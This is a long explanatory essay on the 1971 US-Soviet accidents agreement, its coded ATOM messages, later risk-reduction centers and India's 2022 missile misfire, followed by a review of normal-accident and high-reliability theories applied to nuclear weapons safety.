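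These groups finished well before the main talks. In August 1971 President Nixon allowed his delegation to conclude the accidents agreement without waiting for the rest of SALT (National Security Council, *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War*, 1971). He insisted on consulting allies and Congress before signing. The two governments signed it on September 30, 1971, along with a second agreement to add satellite circuits to the hotline. They did not agree on limits on the weapons themselves until May 1972.

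### What each side promised

Under Article 1, each country must maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use "as it deems necessary".

Article 2 requires the two governments to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owns the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it without causing damage.

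Article 3 requires each government to notify the other at once if its warning system detects unidentified objects, or if something seems to be interfering with the system or its communications. This applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. In practice, a government that suspects an attack has to contact the suspected attacker. This makes sense if the alarm is false, because the other side may know what the object is.

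The agreement's wording fits some false alarms better than others. The test data on NORAD's screens in 1979 and the false numbers from its faulty chip in 1980 were not objects, and nobody was interfering with the system in the usual sense. A lawyer could argue that the United States had no duty to report either.

Article 4 requires advance notice of a planned missile launch if the missile will leave the country's territory in the direction of the other side. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, Article 5 requires each government to act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely, and allows it to offer or request information. Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages.

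### Six coded messages

A protocol signed on September 30, 1976 let the two sides send the most urgent notices faster. It gave each side a set of short messages, each consisting of a code word and a number, and both sides kept the full text that went with each number. The National Security Archive believes that the protocol may have been entirely secret until Jimmy Carter's presidential library released it in 2013. The text is attached to the US Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977).

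| Message | Situation | What the full text adds |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident may involve a nuclear detonation | Details will follow |
| ATOM 222 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects | A request for urgent clarification |
| ATOM 333 | Something is interfering with warning systems or their communications | A request for urgent clarification |
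| ATOM 444 | A failed launch has sent a missile without a nuclear weapon beyond the border, or may do so | Details will follow |
| ATOM 555 | The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and might misread the other side's actions | A request for urgent clarification |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred and the other side might misread the sender's actions | Details will follow |

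A government that receives one of these messages must do what it can to reduce the risk of war. If the sender asks for clarification, the recipient must urgently send the information it has.

Ordinary hotline messages were slower than coded ones. The president had to approve the text, directly or through one of three senior officials, and an officer at the Pentagon then confirmed with the White House that it was authentic. The Defense Department estimated that two or three approved sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes. Its translators had needed about ten minutes for a typical Soviet message. If Soviet translators took as long, an American explanation would have taken about 15 minutes to send and translate, roughly half the flight time of a land-based missile. A coded message needs no translation, but someone still has to find out what has happened and get the president's approval.

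### No penalties, inspections or common standard

The agreement sets no penalty for having an accident or for failing to report one. It does not provide for inspections or compensation, even if a stray missile destroys a city. If the two governments disagree about what it requires, they can consult, but only "as mutually agreed".

The agreement also sets no common safety standard. A rule that every weapon must have a coded lock would have been awkward for the United States, whose submarine missiles had none. Inspectors could hardly have checked such a rule without examining the weapons, and a penalty would have required someone to judge a superpower and punish it. These difficulties probably explain much of what the agreement leaves out, though the negotiators may simply have wanted a text they could finish quickly.

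The agreement also leaves each country free to adopt launch on warning, although Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, questioned the policy in one session of the arms talks. In response to a statement that seemed to recommend it, he asked whether a government should plan to launch its missiles on a "possibly fallible reading of signals", according to a document published by the National Security Archive. He suggested that such a plan was inconsistent with real concern about accidental or unauthorized launches.

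### Why a government would report its own accident

Telling an adversary about an accident, as Schelling had suggested, is embarrassing and may reveal military secrets. But the government that had the accident has a strong reason of its own to explain, because the adversary will attack it if the adversary misreads what happened.

This can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose that an accident has just happened. Let m be the chance that the adversary responds with war if nobody explains, n the lower chance if the government reports at once, and W the loss from such a war. Reporting costs the government E in embarrassment and lost secrets, plus any penalty P for having had the accident. If it keeps quiet, it pays those costs only if the adversary learns the truth anyway, which has probability d. Reporting is better when

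(m − n)W > (1 − d)(E + P)

If W is 10,000 and an explanation cuts the chance of war from 0.2 percent to 0.05 percent, the left side is 15. If E is 10, there is no penalty, and the chance of discovery is 30 percent, the right side is 7, so the government is better off reporting the accident. A penalty of 20 raises the right side to 21, and the government is then better off hiding it.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate when a penalty does harm. If the chance of discovery were 90 percent, the right side would be only 3 even with the penalty, and the government would still report. So a penalty would do little to discourage reports of an explosion that everyone could see and trace. It does harm when the event is ambiguous, such as a blast of unknown origin that frightens an adversary who may never learn whose weapon it was. A quick explanation is most valuable in these cases.

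If nobody else noticed the accident, nobody can misread it, so m is close to zero and the government has no reason to report it even if there is no penalty. The agreement doesn't require a report in that case either, because the accident creates no risk of war. Neither side was therefore ever likely to learn much about the other's near-misses through the agreement.

A penalty for concealment alone would instead encourage governments to report accidents, but it would be hard to apply because the accuser would have to prove that a government knew about the accident and chose not to report it. There is also a serious argument for penalizing the accident itself, because governments might spend more on safety if they knew they would be penalized for failures. The negotiators would then have had to weigh fewer accidents against worse communication after each one, and in 1971 communication in a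 crisis was the more pressing problem.

The adversary also has to believe the report. An attacker could call its first missile an accident to delay retaliation. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an incoming missile is an attack, and that a government would send a message after 95 percent of real accidents, while 30 percent of attackers would send a false one. By Bayes' rule, the message should lower the leader's estimate to about 7 percent. If every attacker would lie, the estimate would be about 21 percent, so the message would be useless. Survivable forces help as well, because an attacker gains little from the trick if the victim can wait and still retaliate.

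### Objections and the hotline's record

One criticism of the agreement is that its duties are vague and each government judges its own compliance. Under the phrase "as it deems necessary", a country could neglect the locks on its nuclear weapons for years without clearly breaking Article 1. The notification duties depend on whether an incident "could create a risk" of nuclear war, and the government best placed to judge that often has the most to hide.

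The usual defense of the notification duty is that it needs little enforcement, because a government that fears a mistaken attack will want to send the message, and the agreement gives it a channel and prepared words. This argument is good for visible accidents but much weaker for Article 1, because a government that believes its weapons are already safe enough has no such immediate reason to improve them. As a safety rule, Article 1 adds little to what each government would have done anyway.

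A second complaint is that the hotline has few recorded uses, and that the best-documented ones did not involve accidents. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged 20 hotline messages while they tried to arrange a cease-fire. The United States used the line to explain the movements of its fleet. But the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to warn of a clash that could lead to "a grave catastrophe", and President Johnson responded by moving the fleet closer to Syria. In 1971, during the India-Pakistan war, Henry Kissinger sent a hotline message "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Barack Obama used the line in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the U.S. election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

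Miller concludes from cases like these that the hotline only carries messages, which can calm the other side, frighten it, or deceive it. Analysts have also doubted that the hotline would survive a nuclear exchange, when leaders would most need it to stop an accidental war. Miller still regards it as worthwhile insurance.

The lack of recorded accident notices is weak evidence either way. In 1977 the Defense Department noted that presidents had chosen not to publish their uses of the hotline, except those of 1967, and that it had been used infrequently since then. Governments may have sent notices secretly, had no accidents that met the agreement's test, or kept quiet about some that did.

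### Later agreements

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in June 1973. It requires the two countries to begin urgent consultations whenever there appears to be a risk of nuclear conflict, including one arising from a dispute between other countries. Another Arab-Israeli war began that October. The two governments used the hotline again, but despite their promise to consult, both evidently still took risks, and they came close to a clash.

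In the early 1980s, Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner led a group that proposed centers to watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. The group also wanted the centers to host discussions of nuclear doctrine and help the United States and the Soviet Union manage incidents of nuclear terrorism. The two governments signed a narrower agreement in September 1987. Each set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its capital, and the centers began exchanging treaty notifications in April 1988.

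Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking the senators' plan in order to limit Congress's influence. But *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov 2023) points out that CIA reports from the talks suggest the Americans had proposed broader roles and the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. Among other things, the centers carry the launch notices that Article 4 of the 1971 agreement requires. They do not replace the hotline, and the US State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* says they have no role in managing crises.

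Those notices had a large gap, because a country did not have to announce a test if the missile stayed within its own territory or flew away from the other side. In May 1988 the two governments agreed to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, with the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. For a submarine launch, the sender needs to name only the sea or the quarter of the ocean, so the notice does not reveal the submarine's position. The text appears in Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009). There was good reason to want such notices, since a Soviet training launch had already caused one American threat assessment conference.

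The centers exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year, and later more than 25,000 under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons. Staff test the line every two hours. Most of the messages are routine, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that their number does not show that the danger has fallen. They rely instead on two cases.

On September 11, 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, told Moscow through the centers that the alert "is not directed at Russia". No treaty required this message, since Article 5 calls for such reassurance only after a nuclear incident.

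The other case is the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch in advance, but for unknown reasons the notice never reached the officers watching the radars. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it would have reached them if Norway had been able to send it through the Russian center, which is part of the defense ministry. That seems likely, though the notice could have been lost inside that ministry too. The case also exposes a weakness in the 1971 agreement, which requires a government to send a notice but does not ensure that it reaches the radar operators.

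### What remains in force in 2026

The 1971 agreement has no expiry date. Russia Matters listed it as still in force in January 2020, along with the hotline memorandum and the agreements of 1973 and 1987, and neither government appears to have left any of them since. They have outlasted the treaties that limited weapons, the last of which, New START, expired on February 5, 2026 (Sobhan, *New START*, 2026). Its expiry removed the legal basis for much of the centers' traffic.

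Russia and the United States were probably still exchanging launch notices in August 2026. That month, the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range ballistic missiles and space rockets. The Russian foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unsound but said that Russia already exchanges such notices with the United States, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet, so this is Russia's own account of its conduct, but the United States could easily expose a false claim about notices it was supposed to receive.

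The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, Donald Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping, also agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, published by Sputnik, another Russian state outlet. They repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a sentence that also appears in the preamble to the 1987 agreement. China is not a party to any of these US–Russian agreements.

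### India's stray missile, March 2022

India and Pakistan borrowed much of the 1971 model for an accidents agreement they signed on February 21, 2007. Like the 1971 text, the *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, leaves each side to maintain and improve its safeguards "as it deems necessary". The two governments must notify each other immediately of any nuclear weapons accident that could create a risk of nuclear war between them or of radioactive fallout that would harm both countries. They are to use the existing hotlines between their foreign ministries and between their military operations chiefs. Unlike the 1971 text, the agreement does not mention unauthorized use or false warnings.

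In *Cooperative Measures to Support the Indo-Pak Agreement on Reducing Risk from Accidents* (2014), Mishra and Ahmed, an Indian and a Pakistani analyst, noted that there was no public information on how the two countries were carrying out the agreement. They thought the governments still needed to decide what information they would send after an accident.

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It landed about 125 kilometers inside the country and damaged a wall in a residential area, but hurt nobody. India's defense ministry admitted the mistake two days later. It called the incident "deeply regrettable", blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and announced an inquiry, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

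The 2007 agreement probably did not require even that much. BrahMos missiles can carry nuclear warheads, but this one did not, so the incident was hardly an accident "relating to nuclear weapons". The agreement may also have lapsed. It runs for five years at a time, and the extension announced in *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017) ended in February 2022, a few weeks before the launch, unless the two governments had renewed it again. Another agreement between them, reproduced in the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing*, covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and this was an unplanned launch of a cruise missile.

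The American and Soviet negotiators had foreseen almost exactly this case. The message ATOM 444 is for a missile without a nuclear weapon that crosses the border after a failed launch. India and Pakistan had hotlines but no publicly known equivalent of that message. Even an instant warning might have come too late, since a supersonic missile covers 125 kilometers in about six minutes at most. But India could still have used it to tell Pakistan that no more missiles were coming.

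India's delay is also a problem for the theory that governments report accidents out of self-interest. The missile had landed in Pakistan, so India could not hide it and, by the inequality above, should have explained at once. Perhaps Indian officials thought Pakistan was unlikely to retaliate, or spent the two days finding out what had happened. Whatever the reason, a government with a motive to report an accident eventually may not have a motive to report it within minutes.

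Pakistan did not retaliate. Arab News' *India fires three officers for accidentally launching missile into Pakistan in March* reports that it demanded to know what safety mechanisms India had to prevent accidental launches. The Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper, attributed the calm on both sides to the absence of casualties. It probably also helped that a single missile damaging a wall does not look like the start of a war, and that Pakistan's leaders were not choosing between launching at once and losing their arsenal. According to Mishra and Ahmed, both countries stored their warheads disassembled and away from the missiles, at least as of 2014. India's explanation cannot account for Pakistan's restraint in the first two days, because India had not yet published one. Restraint would have been much harder if the same missile had hit a crowded building during a border crisis.

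The only punishment came from India itself, which dismissed three air force officers on August 23. ThePrint's *3 IAF officers sacked for accidental firing of BrahMos missile* (2022) reported that a commanding officer of the missile unit was among them. The inquiry found that the three had departed from standard operating procedures, whereas the defense ministry had first blamed a malfunction. Identifying who was to blame only partly answers Pakistan's question of why mistakes by three officers were enough to launch a missile.

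## Why organizations that guard nuclear weapons still have accidents

Social scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether a well-run organization can prevent failures like India's stray missile or can only make them less frequent. The answer affects how much a threat of punishment can achieve, because the threat depends on a government being able to make its weapons safe if it wants to.

### Two theories of accidents

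The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These technologies are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last in a fixed order, with little slack. Small faults can therefore combine in surprising ways before anyone has time to work out what is happening. Perrow called these "normal accidents" because such systems make them likely in the long run, though they may still be rare.

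The usual example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a relief valve stuck open and the operators had to interpret confusing and partly contradictory readings. The operators had been trained for the faults they expected, but not for this combination.

High-reliability theory began with the opposite observation, that some hazardous organizations had far fewer accidents than expected. A Berkeley group led by Todd LaPorte noticed this in the mid-1980s and studied air traffic control, a California power company and two American aircraft carriers, mostly by watching people do their ordinary work (Bourrier, *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, 2011). Scott Sagan, who later tested both theories on nuclear weapons, fairly summarized the group's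 view as being that people are fallible, but organizations that are "properly designed and managed" can compensate for human frailties (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

Sagan's chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, lists three ways to prevent accidents: backup safeguards, learning from mistakes, and a culture of reliability that depends on training and discipline. All three need leaders who give safety priority. The Berkeley researchers might have disagreed about learning from mistakes. Bourrier writes that they doubted trial and error was the best way to manage such risks, because a single error in the organizations they studied could end the whole industry.

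Nuclear command is a good place to compare the theories. Large arsenals and their warning networks are complex, and governments couple them tightly on purpose so that they can retaliate promptly. But the armed forces also have money, strict discipline and every reason to avoid a catastrophe. The theories lead to different expectations:

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
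| Backup safeguards | One device or person catches another's failure | Backups add complexity, and one event can defeat several of them |
| Learning | Commanders find the cause of an incident and change the procedure | Blame and secrecy hide the cause, and the same errors return |
| Discipline | Training makes crews dependable | Loyalty to the unit encourages cover-ups |
| Long-run record | Good management can prevent serious accidents | A serious accident will happen eventually |

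### Sagan's test

There has been no accidental nuclear war, but that does not settle the matter, because a pessimist can say the accident has not happened yet and an optimist can count every near-miss as a success. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan therefore used formerly classified records to find out whether backups had worked as planned, whether reports of trouble had reached senior commanders, and whether anyone had then changed the procedures. He concentrated on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and added some later episodes.

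He considered the United States a hard test for the pessimists, because its armed forces were highly professional and under firm civilian control. If they had these problems, countries without these advantages would probably have worse ones.

Early in the Cuban missile crisis, Strategic Air Command secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten intercontinental test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It left the tenth, an Atlas, ready for a test flight that was already scheduled, and the base launched it over the Pacific at 4 a.m. on October 26. Senior leaders in Washington were watching the alert status of the Soviet missiles in Cuba and did not know about the launch, according to a passage from Sagan in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010).

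The danger came from two approved plans that overlapped. No equipment had failed, and nobody had disobeyed an order. Sagan found that nobody responsible had considered how the launch might look to Soviet intelligence officers if they had learned about the nine warheads. No American safeguard covered this risk. The risk was lower because the Soviet Union did not yet have a satellite that could detect missile launches.

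Two days later NORAD received word that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba, just as a real satellite came into the radar's view near the island. Control room officers took the simulation for an attack. They discovered the mistake only after the missile's expected arrival time passed without an explosion in Tampa. Test data got into NORAD's live displays again in 1979.

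The crisis also produced an incident that no planner would have foreseen. On October 25, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off an alarm. At an air base in Wisconsin, the alarm wrongly signaled that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan's third main case began with a safety measure. Strategic Air Command relied on a radar station at Thule, Greenland, to warn of Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, commanders would not know whether its communications had failed or a Soviet bomb had destroyed it. NORAD installed sensors there to detect a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command also wanted its own confirmation, so it kept a B-52 from the airborne alert force, armed with hydrogen bombs, circling overhead.

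On January 21, 1968, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the Thule runway. Fire destroyed its four bombs and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion. Over the next four months, crews removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris, according to Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps*.

A nuclear explosion close to the station could have knocked out the radar, triggered the bomb sensors and destroyed the aircraft that was there to check on them. Commanders would then have had three signs of a Soviet attack, all caused by one American accident. Sagan found no evidence that anyone at the Pentagon or Strategic Air Command had imagined this. The weapons were designed so that a fire or impact that set off the conventional explosive at one point should not compress the nuclear material evenly, which made a nuclear explosion unlikely. High-reliability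 theorists can fairly call that design a success, but the bomber had still added a way for the warning system to fail.

The armed forces learned little from the incidents of 1962. Sagan reports that they did not change the relevant procedures after the Vandenberg launch or the false warning about Tampa. When American commands went on alert during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, they repeated many of the same dangerous operations.

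### Three safeguards and one shared cause

The Thule case illustrates a general problem with adding up safeguards. Suppose that a weapon has three, and that each fails in 1 accident out of 1,000. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same accident is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

or 1 in a billion. Now suppose that one kind of event, such as an aircraft breaking up in a particular way, defeats all three together, and that this happens in 1 accident out of 100,000. The total chance of failure is then about

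0.00001 + 0.000000001 ≈ 0.00001

which is roughly 10,000 times the first estimate. The three safeguards are as good as before. The error was in treating them as independent.

A fourth safeguard would hardly help if a single event could defeat all four. The chance of all four failing independently would be 1 in a trillion, but the chance of a shared failure would keep the total risk at about 1 in 100,000. If the fourth safeguard also made the system harder to understand, and so raised the chance of a shared failure to 1 in 80,000, the total risk would rise by a quarter.

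Engineers who tested each safeguard separately could easily miss the shared cause, because it accounts for only 1 percent of any one safeguard's failures. Experience is unlikely to reveal it either, since even after 10,000 accidents there would be about a 90 percent chance that it had never appeared.

Even with the shared cause included, adding a second safeguard would cut the risk roughly ninetyfold, from about 1 in 1,000. A third would cut the remaining risk by only another 9 percent. After that, engineers would do better to look for the shared cause, such as the breakup of the bomber at Goldsboro.

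People can undermine backups as well. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, asked whether hiring more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001 might make the sites less secure. Besides shared failures, he worried about shirking, when each guard leaves a task to the others, and overcompensation, when people take greater risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three ideas, including shared failures. A simulation can show that these mechanisms are coherent, but not how often they operate at real sites.

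Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, thought that people could take Sagan's argument too far. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, he wrote that Sagan's points show that managers need to think carefully about how many guards to hire but, as Sagan had conceded, do not show that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit.

### The reply from high-reliability scholars

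Sagan's book turned two lines of research, one he called optimistic and the other pessimistic, into a debate. In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published responses from both sides. LaPorte denied that the theories competed and described his group's work as a follow-up to Perrow's. Perrow rejected this and suspected LaPorte's group at Berkeley of getting too close to the organizations they studied and losing their objectivity.

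The Berkeley group's better defense was that its original claims were modest. It had picked organizations that already had outstanding records, so its findings could not show that good management would make any organization safe. Group member Gene Rochlin regretted the label "high reliability" because it suggested an absolute standard, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. The group also had evidence that Sagan lacked. He and Perrow worked mainly from documents written after something had gone wrong, which contain little about the many days when crews notice a problem and fix it.

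Sagan gives a political explanation in his 1994 article "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability" and makes a similar case in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Some leaders may put safety first, but others care more about output, the size of their unit or their own promotion. Strategic Air Command's bomber over Thule fits this account because the command wanted to control its own source of warning. Researchers who assume that everyone in an organization shares the goal of safety overlook much of the problem.

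High-reliability theory and Perrow's theory can both explain a near-miss, so it is more useful to ask what stopped it from getting worse. Officers caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing displays with independent sensors, which is how high-reliability theory expects backups to work. In the Tampa case, only the absence of an explosion showed that the warning was false, and at Vandenberg the outcome depended on what Soviet intelligence happened not to know. This evidence suggests that backups work well against faults their designers foresaw but poorly against unforeseen combinations of faults. That is closer to Perrow's theory, though it does not establish his conclusion that a catastrophe will eventually happen.

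Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), engineers at MIT, argued that the two schools had talked past each other, partly because they had not distinguished reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but a system of reliable parts can still be unsafe. When the bomb fell from the wreckage at Goldsboro, its parachute and battery worked reliably, which brought it closer to exploding.

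In the passage that Milan reproduces, Sagan attributes the problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety". He did not accuse the armed forces of incompetence.

### Launch procedures and new nuclear states

Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman launch officer, published *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* in the same year as Sagan's book. He worried most about plans to launch missiles before an attack could destroy command posts and communications. Officers would have to detect an attack, assess it, brief the president and send out his order, all within the flight time of a missile. In Perrow's terms, planners had tightened the coupling of a system that was already complex. Blair later campaigned to take missiles off high alert so that nobody could launch them within minutes.

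The time available to check a warning shrank over the Cold War. In the 1950s, when bombers would have carried out an attack, each superpower had many hours. Missiles cut this to about thirty minutes in the 1960s, and submarines off the coast cut it to less than ten in the 1970s. Sagan points out that rivals with a common border, such as India and Pakistan, have very little time from the start. He recommended that the United States and Russia copy some newer nuclear states, which kept small arsenals, stored the parts of their weapons separately and left the warheads in civilian hands.

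A leader who fears a sudden attack on his capital may also give officers authority to fire without further orders. Saddam Hussein did this with chemical and biological weapons during the Gulf War of 1990–91. He told senior commanders to fire at Israel if they believed Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack, and they could treat a loss of contact with the capital as evidence of one. On January 28, 1991, American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, causing an explosion so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments both asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon. Those governments had access to satellite data. An Iraqi officer without such data who had lost contact with Baghdad might have been certain that the explosion was nuclear.

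### The Minot–Barksdale error

In August 2007, in peacetime, the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads. Airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were preparing to send cruise missiles without nuclear warheads to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, but they loaded six that still had their warheads onto a B-52. The plane sat overnight at Minot and then flew to Barksdale. About 36 hours passed before anyone realized what the missiles were carrying. A book review in Physics Today, *Is there command and control over our nuclear weapons*, cites the flight as evidence that problems of nuclear control persist.

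The warheads were not armed, and there was little danger of a nuclear explosion. But several groups should have checked the missiles before takeoff, and none noticed the warheads. This resembles Sagan's shirking problem, in which each person relies on somebody else's check. It fits Perrow's theory less well, because loading a bomber is neither very complex nor tightly coupled, and there was plenty of time to look. High-reliability theorists would call it bad management, and they are probably right. Some nuclear accidents are ordinary failures that better supervision could have prevented.

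### Reassessments in 2026

The newest work focuses more on how people get used to danger. Barkett and colleagues draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It can happen without anyone being reckless, even in an organization that completes every required safety step.

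Barkett and colleagues find the same pattern at Three Mile Island and in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and they argue that it is already under way in AI laboratories. They chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in disaster. The Berkeley group had the reverse problem because it chose organizations that had succeeded. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) supports the optimists' view and recommends habits from high-reliability research, such as a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to simplify.

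The disagreement about nuclear weapons is now largely about luck. In *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, the political scientist Sharon Weiner objects to the common story that deterrence "fails safe" because calm decision-makers and technical safeguards prevent disaster. She argues that the record suggests leaders had less control than they thought. Some of her examples are weaker than she implies. She writes that another officer in Stanislav Petrov's place would probably have started a nuclear war, but Pavel Podvig's account of the Soviet command system makes that unlikely. Her Cuban example is stronger, since Kennedy and his advisers threatened the Soviet Union without knowing that nuclear weapons on the island were already operational.

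A country could also go decades without a disaster while facing a serious risk of one. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, lists accidents and unauthorized use among the ways a war might begin, and notes that even a 1 in 1,000 chance per year adds up. The cumulative risk is about 5 percent over 50 years and nearly 10 percent over a century.

### A state is not one chooser

Waltz thought that fear of retaliation would solve most of these problems. He wrote that new nuclear states "have every incentive" to take care of their weapons, because they would not want to suffer retaliation after a warhead accidentally struck another country.

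Sagan replied that Waltz had confused what rational states should do with what real states will do. The American record supports him. In October 1962 the United States already risked destruction if it made a mistake, and the incidents at Vandenberg and NORAD happened anyway. A further threat of sanctions would have added very little. The officers involved cared about avoiding nuclear war but did not see how their own routines could lead to one.

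A foreign threat is addressed to a government, but military organizations and civilian bureaucracies control the weapons, as Sagan notes in an article summarized on the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Arms Control* page. The president or prime minister has to turn the threat into instructions, money and inspections, and the people who carry them out may have different interests. According to The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, every American president from Kennedy onward called for plans to fight a controlled nuclear war and believed by the end of his term that he had them. None of them had such plans, partly because the armed forces wanted to keep their autonomy. If presidents could not get plans they had asked for, a foreign government should not expect to achieve much by threatening them.

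Officials sometimes take nuclear risks to protect their own programs. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead launched 800 kilometers across China. Nie apparently understood the danger, but he thought the weapons program needed a dramatic success to keep political radicals from taking it over, which he saw as a more immediate threat than anything a foreign government might do.

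### Blame and concealment

An organization can punish the people who handle its weapons, but this may stop them from reporting mistakes. Sagan describes how, after an accident, senior officers have good reason to blame a low-ranking operator, because that clears them of responsibility and is easier than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting incidents whenever they can.

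Suppose a missile base has 100 near-misses a year and its crews report 80 of them. A new commander punishes mistakes severely. Crews become more careful and have 80 near-misses the next year, but they report only 24. The commander sees a 70 percent fall in reports and concludes that the base is much safer. The base is somewhat safer for the moment, but he now hears about less than a third of its near-misses and may not learn of a problem that later causes a disaster.

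At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them independently. This seriously violated the safety rules and created a real possibility of unauthorized use. When investigators looked into it afterward, someone altered the evidence to hide the violation from higher authorities, so the people who could have prevented a repetition never learned of it.

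Rewards can distort reports too. In 1992 a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania said he had found a virus in the computer that ran its safety systems. Investigators later concluded that he had put it there himself to earn a bonus for improving safety.

Military secrecy makes all this worse, because outsiders cannot notice what insiders leave out. The official list of American accidents might be hundreds of entries longer under a broader definition, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Safety is even harder for states that build weapons covertly. They divide the work into small compartments, so few people can judge the safety of the whole, and the public cannot challenge the officials in charge through open debate. They also cannot conduct full-scale tests. When South African engineers reviewed their country's first nuclear device, they decided its design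 could not meet the safety standards they were then developing.

A government that fears foreign penalties may also discourage written records or restrict an investigation, in case the findings leak. It would then learn less about how to prevent the next accident.

### When outside pressure forced repairs

Dismissals and public embarrassment have nevertheless led to improvements. The Minot error became public because somebody told the *Military Times*, a newspaper group. The Air Force removed several commanders. In 2008 officials discovered another error, a mistaken shipment of missile nose-cone parts to Taiwan, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the civilian head of the Air Force and its top general. The following year the Air Force created Global Strike Command to take charge of its nuclear bombers and missiles. These dismissals were unusual because they reached the people who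 set priorities and budgets, who normally escape blame because it falls on operators.

Civilian officials had earlier forced an end to airborne alert after the bomber crashes of the 1960s. Strategic Air Command still planned to send armed B-52s over Thule in a future crisis, so the pressure changed the command's daily practice more than its thinking. Sandia's warnings about older bombs also led to little action until a senator and the *Washington Post* took an interest. After the false alarm of 1979, NORAD quickly got the separate test facility it had previously failed to get.

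It is hard to know how much of this was due to punishment, because each scandal also brought money, new authority and the attention of people who could overrule the officers in charge. Those might have been enough without any dismissals. Publicity also works only on mistakes that come to light, so it can encourage people to hide mistakes better as well as fix them.

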